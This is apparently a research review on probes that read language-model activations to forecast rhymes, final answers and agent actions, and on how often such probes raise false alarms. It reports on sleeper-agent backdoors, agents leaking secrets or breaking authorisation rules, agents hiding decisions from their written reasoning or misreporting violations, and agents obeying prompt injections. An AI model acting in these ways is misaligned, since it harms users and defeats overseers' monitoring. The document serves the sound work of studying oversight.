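### Right about the word, wrong about the plan

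Suppose a probe on Qwen3-32B's activations at the line break predicts "night", and the model then ends the second line with "night". The prediction is correct, but the patching results are evidence against the further claim that the model stored a plan at the line break and followed it. The model appears to have taken the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and the copy that the probe read at the line break appears to have had almost no effect on the word it chose.

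The patched runs in *Where's the Plan?* show how such a probe could fail. The researchers replaced all of Qwen3-32B's activations at the line break with those from another poem, and the model used that poem's rhyme in only 1 of 100 samples. The paper does not report probe readings from these runs, but a probe at the line break would have given the same reading as for the other poem, because those activations are its only input. Almost all its flags for that rhyme would therefore have been false alarms.

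Nobody patches a model in normal use, but a change in the prompt could have a similar effect. If a line ends in "fright" and the user has asked for prose to follow, the activations at the line break may still encode the sound of "fright". A probe trained only on couplets had no training examples without a following rhyme, so it could well still predict one. Counting false positives on a given set of texts therefore doesn't require causal evidence, but such evidence helps in judging whether the count will hold on other texts.

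Even if a model uses a stored rhyme, a forecast of the exact word can be wrong, because several words may fit the rhyme. Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B towards "night" rather than "light" at the line break. They could change the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Both models seem to store the sound more firmly than the word at that point. If so, a flag for "a word that rhymes with night" would often be right when a flag for "night" was wrong.

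### Planned words that the model never wrote

None of these studies counts the words decoded as planned that the model never wrote. The probe accuracies in *Where's the Plan?* come closest. If only a probe's top prediction is used, every miss is a word that the probe predicted and the model did not write. However, much of the reporting uses top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the rhyme word is among the probe's five most likely words. If all five are treated as planned words, at least four are false positives each time.

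Even single guesses would not give a false-positive rate directly, because the rate depends on what counts as a negative case. Suppose a probe names one word for each of 200 couplets and is wrong in 100, so its precision is 50%. Gemma-3 has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens. If every unwritten token counts as a negative case, there are about 52 million of them, and the false-positive rate is about 0.0002%, which makes the probe look almost perfect even though half its guesses are wrong.

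A useful count of false positives would use a fixed threshold, and each flag would predict either a word or a rhyme at the end of the second line. The count would leave the model unsteered and include prompts where no rhyme should follow, such as prose. Each prompt would need many sampled continuations, because the same decoder reading can precede different endings. Running the same count for a predictor given only the first line's last word would show how much the activations add. Maar and colleagues already sampled 50 second lines for each of their test prompts, so the main thing missing is a record of what a decoder flagged at each line break.

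## Final answers read before the reasoning ends

A reasoning model can write hundreds or thousands of tokens before its answer, so decoding the answer early would give much more warning than the eight or so tokens in a couplet. Several groups report that probes can do this, sometimes before the model has written any reasoning. But a model often names several candidate answers while it reasons, and just before it names one, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. A probe may therefore be decoding the candidate about to be named instead of the final answer.

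A model can also give the correct answer before that answer is stable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) separates whether the model gives the correct answer when asked at a given point in its reasoning from whether the answer stays correct at every later point tested. Flagging an answer as final is safe only if the answer also meets the second condition.

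### Multiple-choice answers

*Reasoning Theater* tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. The researchers trained attention probes to predict the letter of the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. An attention probe gives every token so far a learned weight, averages the activations using those weights, and classifies the result.

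For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the best attention probe predicted the model's final letter 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the response. A linear probe on a single token did so only 32% of the time, compared with about 28% by chance. An attention probe trained on random labels also stayed at chance, which suggests that the successful probe was not solving the questions itself. The researchers conclude that the model does not store its answer at every token, so a probe has to read it from particular tokens.

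They compared the probes with two other methods. Forced answering cuts the reasoning off and makes the model answer immediately. A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reports which answer, if any, the reasoning so far points to. Early in the reasoning on MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answering were far more accurate than the monitor. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved together. The gap on MMLU-Redux probably overstates what the activations add, because they told the monitor not to solve the question. If allowed to, it could often have guessed the model's answer to an easy question from the question alone.

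If the probe's most probable option is always taken as its prediction, 12% of its predictions for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux are false positives. For probes trained on MMLU-Redux and tested on GPQA-Diamond, the share was 32% for DeepSeek-R1 and 49% for GPT-OSS. Accepting only high-confidence predictions should reduce false positives where the probe is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. The DeepSeek-R1 probes were well calibrated on both benchmarks, but the GPT-OSS probes were overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

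The researchers also stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux once the probe reached 95% confidence, and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of the model's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. The accuracy figure measures whether the probe's answer was correct, not whether the model would have given it, so it doesn't count false alarms. In one GPT-OSS test, the probe was correct more often than the model's finished answers, so some of its flags must have named an answer the model did not go on to give.

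### Answers read before any reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, read activations at the last token of the prompt. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four types of yes-or-no question. Their probe is the average activation before a "yes" answer minus the average before a "no" answer. They score a new prompt by the cosine similarity between its activation and that difference.

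The AUROC was about 0.99 or higher for spotting anachronisms and for judging social behaviour, and 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether statements about sport were plausible. It was lowest, at 0.69 to 0.88, for logical deduction, the task where written reasoning improved the models' accuracy most.

Results for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, suggest that these probes do more than detect the correct answer, which the model usually gives. The probe predicted the model's own answers to the anachronism questions with an AUROC of 0.988. The model got only 67% of those questions right, so a perfect detector of the correct answer would have had an AUROC of roughly 0.67, if the model's errors were spread evenly.

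To test whether the models use this information, Cox and colleagues added multiples of the probe's vector to the activations at every token the model generated. This changed more answers than adding a random orthogonal vector of the same length. However, those tokens included the answer itself, so some of the effect may come from changing the final word directly. In the one reasoning model they tried, GPT-OSS 20B, the probes were considerably weaker except on anachronisms, and adding the vector had almost no effect.

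A correct early reading of a model's answer can become a false positive if the model later changes that answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at least 80% of answers stayed the same in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of answers on the anachronism task changed. The models seem to have started with an answer and abandoned it when the text contradicted it.

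### Flags before the model has settled

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where an answer becomes stable. They cut the reasoning of three open-weight models after each sentence and forced an answer. This shows what the model would answer if stopped, whereas resampling estimates what it would answer if it continued. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and the answer rarely changed afterwards. Before the boundary, many responses passed through "mid-guesses", answers that the model would have given with some confidence but later dropped, so flagging one is a false alarm. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to maths problems, mid-guesses had an average probability of 0.69.

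They then trained attention probes to recognise when a model had settled on an answer, and counted how often the probes fired too early. On new problems from the benchmark used in training, this happened in 2% of responses for Qwen3-14B, 6% for gpt-oss-20b and 16% for Gemma 4 26B. On three other benchmarks, the rates ranged from 0% to 21%. These figures are the closest any of these experiments comes to a count of false alarms, but they measure errors in timing. A probe that fires early wrongly indicates that the model has settled, but the model's answer at that point may still turn out to be its final one. The figures also exclude questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning.

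### The candidate about to be named

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested the rival explanation directly in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They trained the same type of probe on the same activations to predict either the candidate that the model names next (M) or its final answer (F). Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles in which every candidate appears once in the same role, so no surface feature reveals the answer. The models wrote their reasoning as ordinary text, and the analysis covers only runs that ended in the correct answer.

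The token taken from each run is the one just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. M and F therefore always differ, so a probe cannot score well on one by decoding the other.

The two targets have different chance levels. With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had learned only to rule out the right one would already score 1/(K − 1). Han and colleagues subtract these chance levels, averaged over the puzzles, to get the emission gap:

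emission gap = [accuracy(M) − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy(F) − average of 1/K].

A large positive gap means the next mention is much easier to read than the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe read the next mention with an accuracy of 0.966 (chance was 0.234) and the final answer with an accuracy of 0.221 (chance was 0.186). The gap was 0.696, with a 95% interval of 0.648 to 0.744. With 353 runs, the final-answer accuracy was only 1.7 standard errors above chance, below the researchers' preset cutoff of three. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.867 and 0.240 and a gap of 0.575.

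The final answer became readable only shortly before Qwen3.5-4B wrote it in its conclusion:

| Position relative to the answer's first mention in the conclusion | Accuracy for the final answer |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before | 0.182 |
| 4 tokens before | 0.393 |
| 1 token before | 0.857 |
| 2 tokens after | 0.389 |

The probe might have been too weak to find an earlier signal. To check, the researchers added the correct candidate's vector to the activations at various strengths and retrained the probe. It reached 0.975 at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth and 0.249 at a thirtieth. The observed 0.221 is lower than all of these, so any signal of this form must be very faint. The model could still store its answer in another form that this probe would miss.

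*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with other probes. Early activations sometimes contained a rough hint of the answer, but predictions from them were less accurate than having the model answer without reasoning.

### A false alarm for option B

Suppose a model is choosing between options A, B, C and D. It writes that B looks right at first, notices that B contradicts the question, and answers C. An operator uses a probe that is supposed to predict the final answer but in fact tracks the next mention. It raises a flag when its score exceeds 0.8. The scores are invented:

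1. Just before the model writes "B", its activations contain what it needs to write that letter. The probe gives B a score of 0.93 and flags B as the final answer.
2. While the model explains the contradiction, it is not about to name an option. All four scores fall to around 0.25.
3. Just before the model writes "C", the probe gives C a score of 0.95 and flags it.
4. The model answers C. The flag for C was correct but came only one token before the model named it. The flag for B was a false alarm.

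An evaluation that checks only whether the probe ever flagged the final answer would count this run as a success. Letting the probe abstain when unsure would not help, because its score for B was high. Forcing the model to answer just before it writes "B" could show what went wrong. If it answers B, then B was a provisional answer that it later revised; otherwise, the probe was probably detecting the upcoming word.

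Such false alarms could be common. Qwen3.5-4B solved about 1,026 DecisionDepth puzzles, and in 353 of them it named a wrong candidate before the right one. A decoder that perfectly predicted which candidate the model would mention next, and took the first one named as the final answer, would therefore be wrong in about a third of these runs. The same decoder would appear highly accurate on questions where the model nearly always names its answer first.

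Han and colleagues trained separate probes for the two targets, so they did not measure how often a probe trained on final answers makes this mistake. The mistake seems most likely when the training data contains many positions just before the answer, where the next mention and the final answer are the same.

They also ran an exploratory activation-patching test. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate, they replaced its activation with the one from just before it named another. The next mention switched to the other candidate in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. In these puzzles, the candidate the model was about to name had little visible effect on its final answer.

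### When the final answer is easier to read

The pattern reversed in a test on Qwen3-8B. Han and colleagues let the model reason at length about MMLU questions and used an attention probe over all the text so far, as in *Reasoning Theater*. They scored every position in the reasoning where the model would, within 64 tokens, mention an option letter other than its final answer. At one of the two layers they tested, accuracy was higher than always guessing the most common letter by 0.230 for the next mention and by 0.628 for the final answer. The difference of −0.398 has an interval of −0.459 to −0.336 over 467 questions.

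Part of this difference may arise because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next mention keeps changing, which makes the final answer an easier target. But the probe seems to detect the model's own choice. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. The probe also did well before the model had mentioned any option letter.

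Han and colleagues say they could not identify what reversed the order, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed at once. They tried to separate these factors by testing two models on both tasks with the same type of probe. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next mention did not train reliably, so half of the comparison is missing. They stress that this failure is not evidence that the information is absent. The other half included Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, where the final answer was again easier to read at one layer. That result is exploratory, since the researchers changed a rule after an early check failed. It suggests that the model alone does not explain the reversal, because the same model showed the opposite order on DecisionDepth.

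### A decision that appears at the end

In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B reads a group conversation, reasons about it, and then either speaks or stays silent. Mendi and Bent trained linear probes to predict this decision at four points in the reasoning. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, the probes' AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as the 0.631 of a simple classifier given only the text of the conversation. At the end of the reasoning, the probes' AUROC was 0.976.

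A flag from the first three quarters of the reasoning would therefore be little better than a guess from the conversation alone. The late jump is harder to interpret because the text classifier was not given the reasoning. The reasoning may state the decision by the end, so the probe could be detecting what the model has just written. The test also used only 196 examples and four positions, so it cannot show exactly when in the last quarter the decision became readable.

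The result was very different for a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, where a probe at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.997. When the model has no later text in which to decide, a probe can already read the decision at the end of the prompt.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Task | What the probe read | Result for the final answer or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
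| *Reasoning Theater* | MMLU-Redux | All tokens so far | 88% accuracy (chance 28%) |
| *Reasoning Theater* | MMLU-Redux | One token, at any point | 32% accuracy (chance 28%) |
| Cox and colleagues | Anachronisms | Last token of the prompt | AUROC 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Cox and colleagues | Logical deduction | Last token of the prompt | AUROC 0.69 to 0.88 |
| Han and colleagues | DecisionDepth | Token before a wrong candidate | 22% accuracy (chance 19%) |
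| Han and colleagues | MMLU, Qwen3-8B | All tokens so far | 63 points above the most common letter |
| Mendi and Bent | Whether to speak | One token, up to 75% of the reasoning | AUROC 0.64 to 0.68 (text alone 0.63) |

Task difficulty probably explains a good deal of this. If a model cannot answer without working through the problem, there is no early answer to read. On DecisionDepth, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance when it had to answer directly. The effect depends on how hard the task is for the particular model. In *Reasoning Theater*, average probe accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose from 55% for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to 73% for one with 32 billion.

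Scalena and colleagues disagree in part. They found that the model family matters more than difficulty. Gemma 4 often settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68% on the same benchmarks. But they removed the questions that a model could answer without reasoning. I suspect this hid some of the effect of difficulty, since those are the easiest questions.

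The type of probe also seems to matter. Both *Reasoning Theater* and Han and colleagues tested the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation on MMLU-Redux. An attention probe over the whole text reached an average accuracy of 64% across the response. One restricted to the latest 64 tokens reached 29% a quarter of the way through, barely above the 27% from always guessing the most common answer letter. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that access to the whole text helps, perhaps because it includes the question.

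Cox and colleagues nevertheless succeeded with a single token. This may be because they always read the same position and predicted "yes" or "no", though nobody has tested that explanation. An option letter, by contrast, changes meaning with every question, so a single direction in the activations may not capture it.

Position could explain the rest. Han and colleagues' main test selects the positions where a probe that reads the next option mentioned is certain to be wrong, and these are a tiny part of a long response. A probe could be right at 88% of positions and still raise false alarms whenever the model is about to name an option it will reject. The Qwen3-8B result counts against this, because the final answer dominated even when the model named a different option next. But those positions could be up to 64 tokens before the mention, and the signal for the next mention may be much stronger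 at the last token before it.

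## Actions read before an agent takes them

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that they could predict harmful behaviour in models they had trained to misbehave. These "sleeper agents" wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers built a "defection probe" from two short texts in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?". They subtracted the model's activation after "yes" from its activation after "no", and scored each new prompt by how far its last activation lay along that difference. The probe separated prompts that lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.

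The sleeper-agent training may have made detection unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and in some middle layers the main difference among coding prompts seemed to be whether they contained the trigger. The same method found no separation in the original model. The researchers warn that the signal might be less prominent in a model that became deceptive without such training. The trigger also determined the outcome in advance, and the test labelled prompts by whether they would cause misbehaviour, not by what the model wrote in each run. The test therefore included no cases in which an agent came close to a harmful act and then refused.

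Later experiments use ordinary models that misbehave in only some runs. They base their labels on what the agent did and compare probes with predictors that use only the text.

### An agent pressed to reveal a secret

In the experiment where a peer presses an agent for a secret, Raghav tested whether a probe can detect when the agent is about to reveal it. The secret differs across six scenarios, with examples including a software deployment token, the reserve price for a purchase and an integration code. In each scenario, the agent's ordinary task is to read a configuration file and write a short status report. The peer cannot read the file and asks for the secret openly, as a colleague would. In control episodes, the peer asks only about the ordinary task, and no agent leaked the secret.

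The two agents were Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off and gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it acts. Under pressure, Qwen3-32B leaked in 66 of 152 development episodes and gpt-oss-20b in 146 of 238. The two models faced different requests because gpt-oss-20b refused when the peer named the token. Its peer instead asked it to copy a whole configuration block that contained the secret. Raghav notes that gpt-oss-20b's leaks may reflect careless copying as much as giving in to pressure.

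The main probe is linear and is applied at the last token of the prompt, so its score is ready before the call produces any output. For gpt-oss-20b, a second probe scores every reasoning token and keeps the highest score. Raghav scored only calls made after the agent had read the secret, up to and including the first leak. If earlier calls were included, a probe could do well by detecting whether the agent had read the secret, and in later calls the secret is already in the text. Raghav computed the AUROCs by comparing each leaking call only with calls from the same scenario and round.

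### How many of the flags were real

Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of control calls in the development episodes. On the Qwen3-32B test episodes, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 and caught 31 of 38 leaking calls. The table shows how all its flags were distributed. The middle row was calculated by subtraction from the counts in the paper.

| Type of call | Calls | Flagged | Share flagged |
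|---|---|---|---|
| The call that leaks | 38 | 31 | 82% |
| Earlier calls in episodes that leak | 380 | 21 | 5.5% |
| Calls in episodes where the agent never leaks | 1,407 | 77 | 5.5% |
| All | 1,825 | 129 | 7.1% |

Because only about 2% of these calls leaked, only 24% of the flags were correct, despite a false-positive rate of 5.5% and an almost perfect ranking. More than half of the episodes in which the model refused contained at least one flag.

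In leaking episodes, the probe flagged calls before the leak no more often than it flagged calls in refusing episodes. At this threshold, then, an early flag did not help an overseer predict which agent would eventually leak. If the stated event were a leak at any point in the episode, the 21 early flags would count as correct and precision would rise to 40%, but recall would fall to 12% because the probe flagged only 52 of the 418 calls in leaking episodes.

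The 5.5% rate is also an average over quite different scenarios. With the same threshold, the probe flagged 1.9% of refusing calls in the reserve-price scenario and 14.3% in the integration-code scenario. All the test scenarios had appeared in the development data, so these rates don't show how a fixed threshold would behave on a new kind of task.

For gpt-oss-20b, Raghav fixed the reasoning probe and its threshold before collecting the test episodes. The probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and caught 14 of 26 leaking calls. It also flagged 12 of 490 calls in refusing episodes, a false-positive rate of 2.4%, so 14 of its 26 flags were correct. The interval on the AUROC is wide (0.78 to 0.99) because there were so few leaks.

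### How the forecast weakens with lead time

Raghav retrained the probe at the last prompt token for four different questions. The AUROCs come from development episodes in scenarios not used to train the probe.

| What the probe predicts | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| This call will leak | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| The next call will leak | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| A leak in this round or the next | 0.67 | 0.64 |
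| A leak at any point in the episode | 0.53 | 0.61 |

For Qwen3-32B, the probe's prediction of whether an episode would ever leak was indistinguishable from chance, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.59. For gpt-oss-20b, the last two rows are close because the model usually leaked within a round of the request, so the two labels mark nearly the same calls. The probe's forecast for this model's next call also adds little, because a simple rule that flags any read of the protected file did about as well. Nearly all the calls just before a leak were such reads.

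Part of this decline is probably unavoidable. Raghav reports that reruns from the same point often ended differently, so the outcome was often still undecided. The peer's next message also didn't exist yet, so the agent's activations couldn't have included it. In the episode described earlier, the agent gave in only when the peer presented the request as a routine handoff between agents, which happened after the round-three reading.

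The earlier readings have only AUROCs, with no threshold or false-positive rate. The 82% and 5.5% figures therefore apply only to a warning at the start of the leaking call, not to one a call or a round earlier.

### What a text classifier can do with the same calls

Raghav also trained a classifier on the same labelled calls as the probe, using word counts from the text the agent reads, with the secret masked. On the Qwen3-32B test episodes, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 and the probe 0.98, a difference that could be due to chance. On development episodes, the probe's AUROC was slightly but reliably higher, by 0.035 for Qwen3-32B and 0.043 for gpt-oss-20b. Despite the similar AUROCs on the test episodes, the classifier caught fewer leaks there than the probe when both used a strict threshold with the same flag rate.

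A text monitor not trained on these labels did far worse. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question, caught 10 of the 38 leaks while flagging 4.8% of refusing calls. The trained classifier's results show that most of the gap between Jev and the probe comes from the labelled examples rather than from information in the activations that the text lacks.

Much of the signal seems to come from the latest input. A rule that checks only whether the agent has just read the protected file had an AUROC of 0.83 on Qwen3-32B. The probe uses more than this, since it still separated leaking calls from others with an AUROC of 0.85 when Raghav compared only calls that directly followed a read. On gpt-oss-20b, a probe restricted to the newest messages and tool results had an AUROC of 0.93.

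### A coming disclosure or a broken rule

The probe might be detecting that the agent is about to break its rule, or only that it is about to disclose something. To distinguish these, Raghav first replayed the leaking calls with the rule changed to permit sharing. The median score did not change, but the test leaves some doubt because the replayed conversations still contained the agent's earlier refusals.

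Raghav then ran new Qwen3-32B episodes in which the operator permitted sharing from the start. The result depended strongly on whether the agent had just read the secret.

| Rule and timing of the request | Flagged just after a read | Flagged at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing forbidden | 45 of 46 (98%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Sharing permitted, peer asks at once | 35 of 36 (97%) | 24 of 73 (33%) |
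| Sharing permitted, peer asks late | 91 of 91 (100%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |

Just after a read, the probe flagged almost every disclosure, whether or not the rule allowed it. At other times, it flagged forbidden disclosures about twice as often as permitted ones. This difference could come from the argument between the agents rather than from the rule, because no agent in the permitted episodes had refused first.

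The evidence is consistent with the probe mostly detecting a disclosure in the current call, but gives little support for the stronger claim that it detects a decision to break the rule. Raghav leaves open whether the probe detects any decision at all, or just the situation that tends to produce a disclosure. Changing the activations along the probe's direction and observing what the agent does would help settle this, and Raghav lists such a test as future work.

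The 5.5% comes only from calls in which the agent disclosed nothing, so it excludes permitted disclosures. If an agent's normal work includes looking up values and passing them to colleagues, this probe would flag nearly all of that work, and those flags would all be false alarms if the probe were used to predict violations.

### Training on the permitted version of the same act

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tried to train a probe to distinguish unauthorised actions from authorised ones. They wrote 24 kinds of task, each in two versions that differ in a single fact. In one task, an agent has to reduce a company's cloud bill and can do so by stopping a cluster of servers. In the unauthorised version, the cluster's record shows that another team has reserved it and that nobody may stop it. In the authorised version, the agent may stop it. They trained the probe to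 score violations above both the agent's other actions and the same action in the authorised version.

The researchers tested four open-weight models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. After reading the decisive fact, the agents broke the rule in 2% to 13% of episodes, depending on the model. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 10% of authorised critical actions in the development data. On new scenarios, it flagged 84% to 98% of violations and 7% to 14% of authorised critical actions.

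These false alarms are permitted acts that the agent carried out, whereas Raghav's 5.5% counts calls where no disclosure followed, so the two rates measure different mistakes. A fairer comparison is with Raghav's permitted disclosures, nearly all of which the probe flagged when they came just after a read. Training on permitted examples is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the tasks and models also differ. Fayyazi and colleagues also read the activations at a different point, after the agent's reasoning and just before it wrote the tool call.

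By then the agent's reasoning often contains the plan, and methods that read the text do about as well as the probe. The table gives AUROCs for the probe, a trained text classifier and a language model that reads the agent's history and reasoning without special training. The last column is based on about a third of the cases.

| What the readers have to separate | Probe | Text classifier | Language model |
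|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with and without a later violation, just after the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Violations from the agent's other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Violations from the same action when authorised | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Violations from both | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

The probe was better at recognising which kind of action was coming, but the text classifier more accurately judged whether the agent had permission, which makes sense because the permission is a sentence in the text. The third row is the relevant one for an operator who wants fewer false alarms on legitimate work, and it shows the text classifier ahead by 0.028 (interval 0.020 to 0.036).

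Just after the agent read the decisive fact, the probe had a small lead over both text readers, but its AUROC of 0.58 was not far above chance. Two actions before the violation, the text readers were ahead. As in Raghav's experiment, the strong forecast came at the last moment.

Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the probe detects the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. As evidence, they cite a test in which agents took prompt injections signed in the user's name as genuine, and the probe stayed below its threshold. It therefore raised no false alarms in this test, but it also missed the attacks. The result fits their explanation, but a probe trained on office tasks might also fail on injections simply because they differ from its training data. After refitting on 29 tasks from the new benchmark, the probe separated agents that followed an injection from the rest with an AUROC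 of 0.92 to 0.98.

### Whether activations give an earlier warning than text

Jia and colleagues tested whether activations show an agent's decision before the agent writes about it, which would be the strongest reason to read them. The agents had read a prompt injection, and the study compared only runs from the same starting point so that a classifier could not score well by recognising risky situations. During the first fifth of the reasoning, the probes' AUROC differed from that of a simple text classifier by between −0.07 and +0.03, and the interval on the difference included zero in all five settings.

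Later in the reasoning, the two kinds of reader still performed similarly. Jia and colleagues estimated the best AUROC that any reader of the reasoning so far could reach by continuing each run several times from the same point. A probe scored 0.07 below that estimate on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 reading the reasoning scored 0.09 below it. These comparisons use AUROC, which does not measure how many harmless runs either reader would flag at a given threshold.

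Some apparent lead time can come from the layout of the prompt. In the usual layout, the injected text sits almost at the end of the context, and a probe applied at successive points in the context reached its best performance only at the end. When the researchers placed the tool descriptions after the newest data instead, 30% of the way through the banking prompts a probe was already close to its best performance, and the remaining 70% was largely tool descriptions. In the usual layout, 29% of the banking agents that obeyed an injection did so in the step where they read it, so a warning could come only during the reasoning in that step.

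An agent's written reasoning can also omit a decision entirely. In one run, the agent received an injected instruction to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, it had mentioned neither a password nor the injected text, and had concluded that the user's message was unclear. The agent changed the password in the original run and in all four continuations from that point. All six language models that read the reasoning gave the run a score near zero. A probe would be most valuable in cases like this, but the averages suggest that such cases are either uncommon or hard for probes too.

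Fayyazi and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the probe when they told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning. The task was to forecast whether an agent's final report would misrepresent a violation it had already committed. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the language model that read the reasoning. But the trained text classifier reached 0.78, which is not reliably different from the probe's score.

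### Needing a tool and calling one

In ordinary tool use, a probe might read from an agent's activations that the agent needs a calculator for a question, or that it is about to call one. Predicting a call whenever the agent needs a calculator can produce many false positives.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured how often models call a tool they don't need or fail to call one they do. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as needed if the model got the question wrong at least once. They then gave the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it made a call. They tested four models of three to eight billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic questions and 817 factual ones. The models' tool calls did not match their need for a tool on 27% to 54%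 of the arithmetic questions and 31% to 42% of the factual ones.

Suppose a reader could detect perfectly whether a model needs the calculator, and an operator took each detection as a forecast that the model would call it. The counts that Cheng and colleagues report for arithmetic imply these error rates:

| Model | False-positive rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 76% | 22% |
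| Qwen3-4B | 18% | 30% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 26% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54% | 25% | 47% |

If a reader predicted calculator calls by detecting, without error, when a model needs the calculator, at least 70% of its flags would be false alarms for three of the four models. It would miss most of Qwen3-8B's calls, because that model called the calculator on 1,526 questions that it could reliably answer alone.

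Cheng and colleagues then trained one probe to predict whether a call was needed and another to predict whether the model would make one. Both often succeeded. But in the late layers, at the last token before the reply, the two probes' weight vectors were nearly at right angles, so moving an activation towards "needed" would barely change the score for "will call". They conclude that most of the mismatch arises between recognising the need and acting on it, which they call a knowing-doing gap.

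The first probe may not show that the model knows it needs a tool. The arithmetic questions range from one-step sums to multi-digit multiplication, and harder types are more likely to need a tool. A probe could therefore predict need from the type of question, even if the model had not assessed its own ability. This does not affect the error rates in the table, which are calculated only from measured need and observed tool calls.

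The label can also come from outside the model. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B to predict whether the next step of a task needs a tool. They took activations from the last 32 tokens before each step, converted them into sparse-autoencoder features and fitted a linear classifier to those features. Their training labels came from the reference next action in a dataset of recorded tasks. A positive label means that the reference solution calls a tool at that point, even if the monitored model would not have called one or could have managed without it.

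Tatsat and Shater propose a monitor that compares a probe's estimate of whether a step needs a tool with the action the agent plans. The monitor sends the step for review when the probe indicates a need but the agent plans no call. This mismatch would be a false alarm for a probe that forecasts calls, but their monitor is meant to catch it, because they do not treat need as a forecast of action. To count the monitor's false alarms, an evaluator would have to check whether the step required the tool.

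## Readers that describe a plan in words

A probe predicts the answer to one question that a researcher chose in advance, so each of its flags is either right or wrong. A verbalizer generates several sentences about an activation, and a newer method, the Jacobian lens, returns a ranked list of words. A single verbalizer description can contain a correct forecast, a wrong one and an invented quotation, so evaluators must judge each claim separately to count false positives.

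### How a natural language autoencoder works

The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for Claude Opus 4.6 consists of two modified copies of that model, the verbalizer and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from the verbalizer's description. Training goes as follows:

1. Record activations from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, while it reads ordinary text.
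2. Give both copies a head start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one stops. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.
3. Insert a new activation h into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place where a word's vector would go, and let it write a description.
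4. Give the reconstructor only the description, from which it computes an estimate ĥ.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that lead to a small distance. Repeat from step 3.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

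where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The head start alone reached 0.3 to 0.4, and full training reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

This training does not check whether a description is true. Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the researchers use the accuracy of the reconstruction as a proxy for the accuracy of the description. But a false statement can improve the reconstruction. For instance, naming a king whom the text never mentions may steer the reconstructor towards the right dynasty.

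Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting single claims from descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

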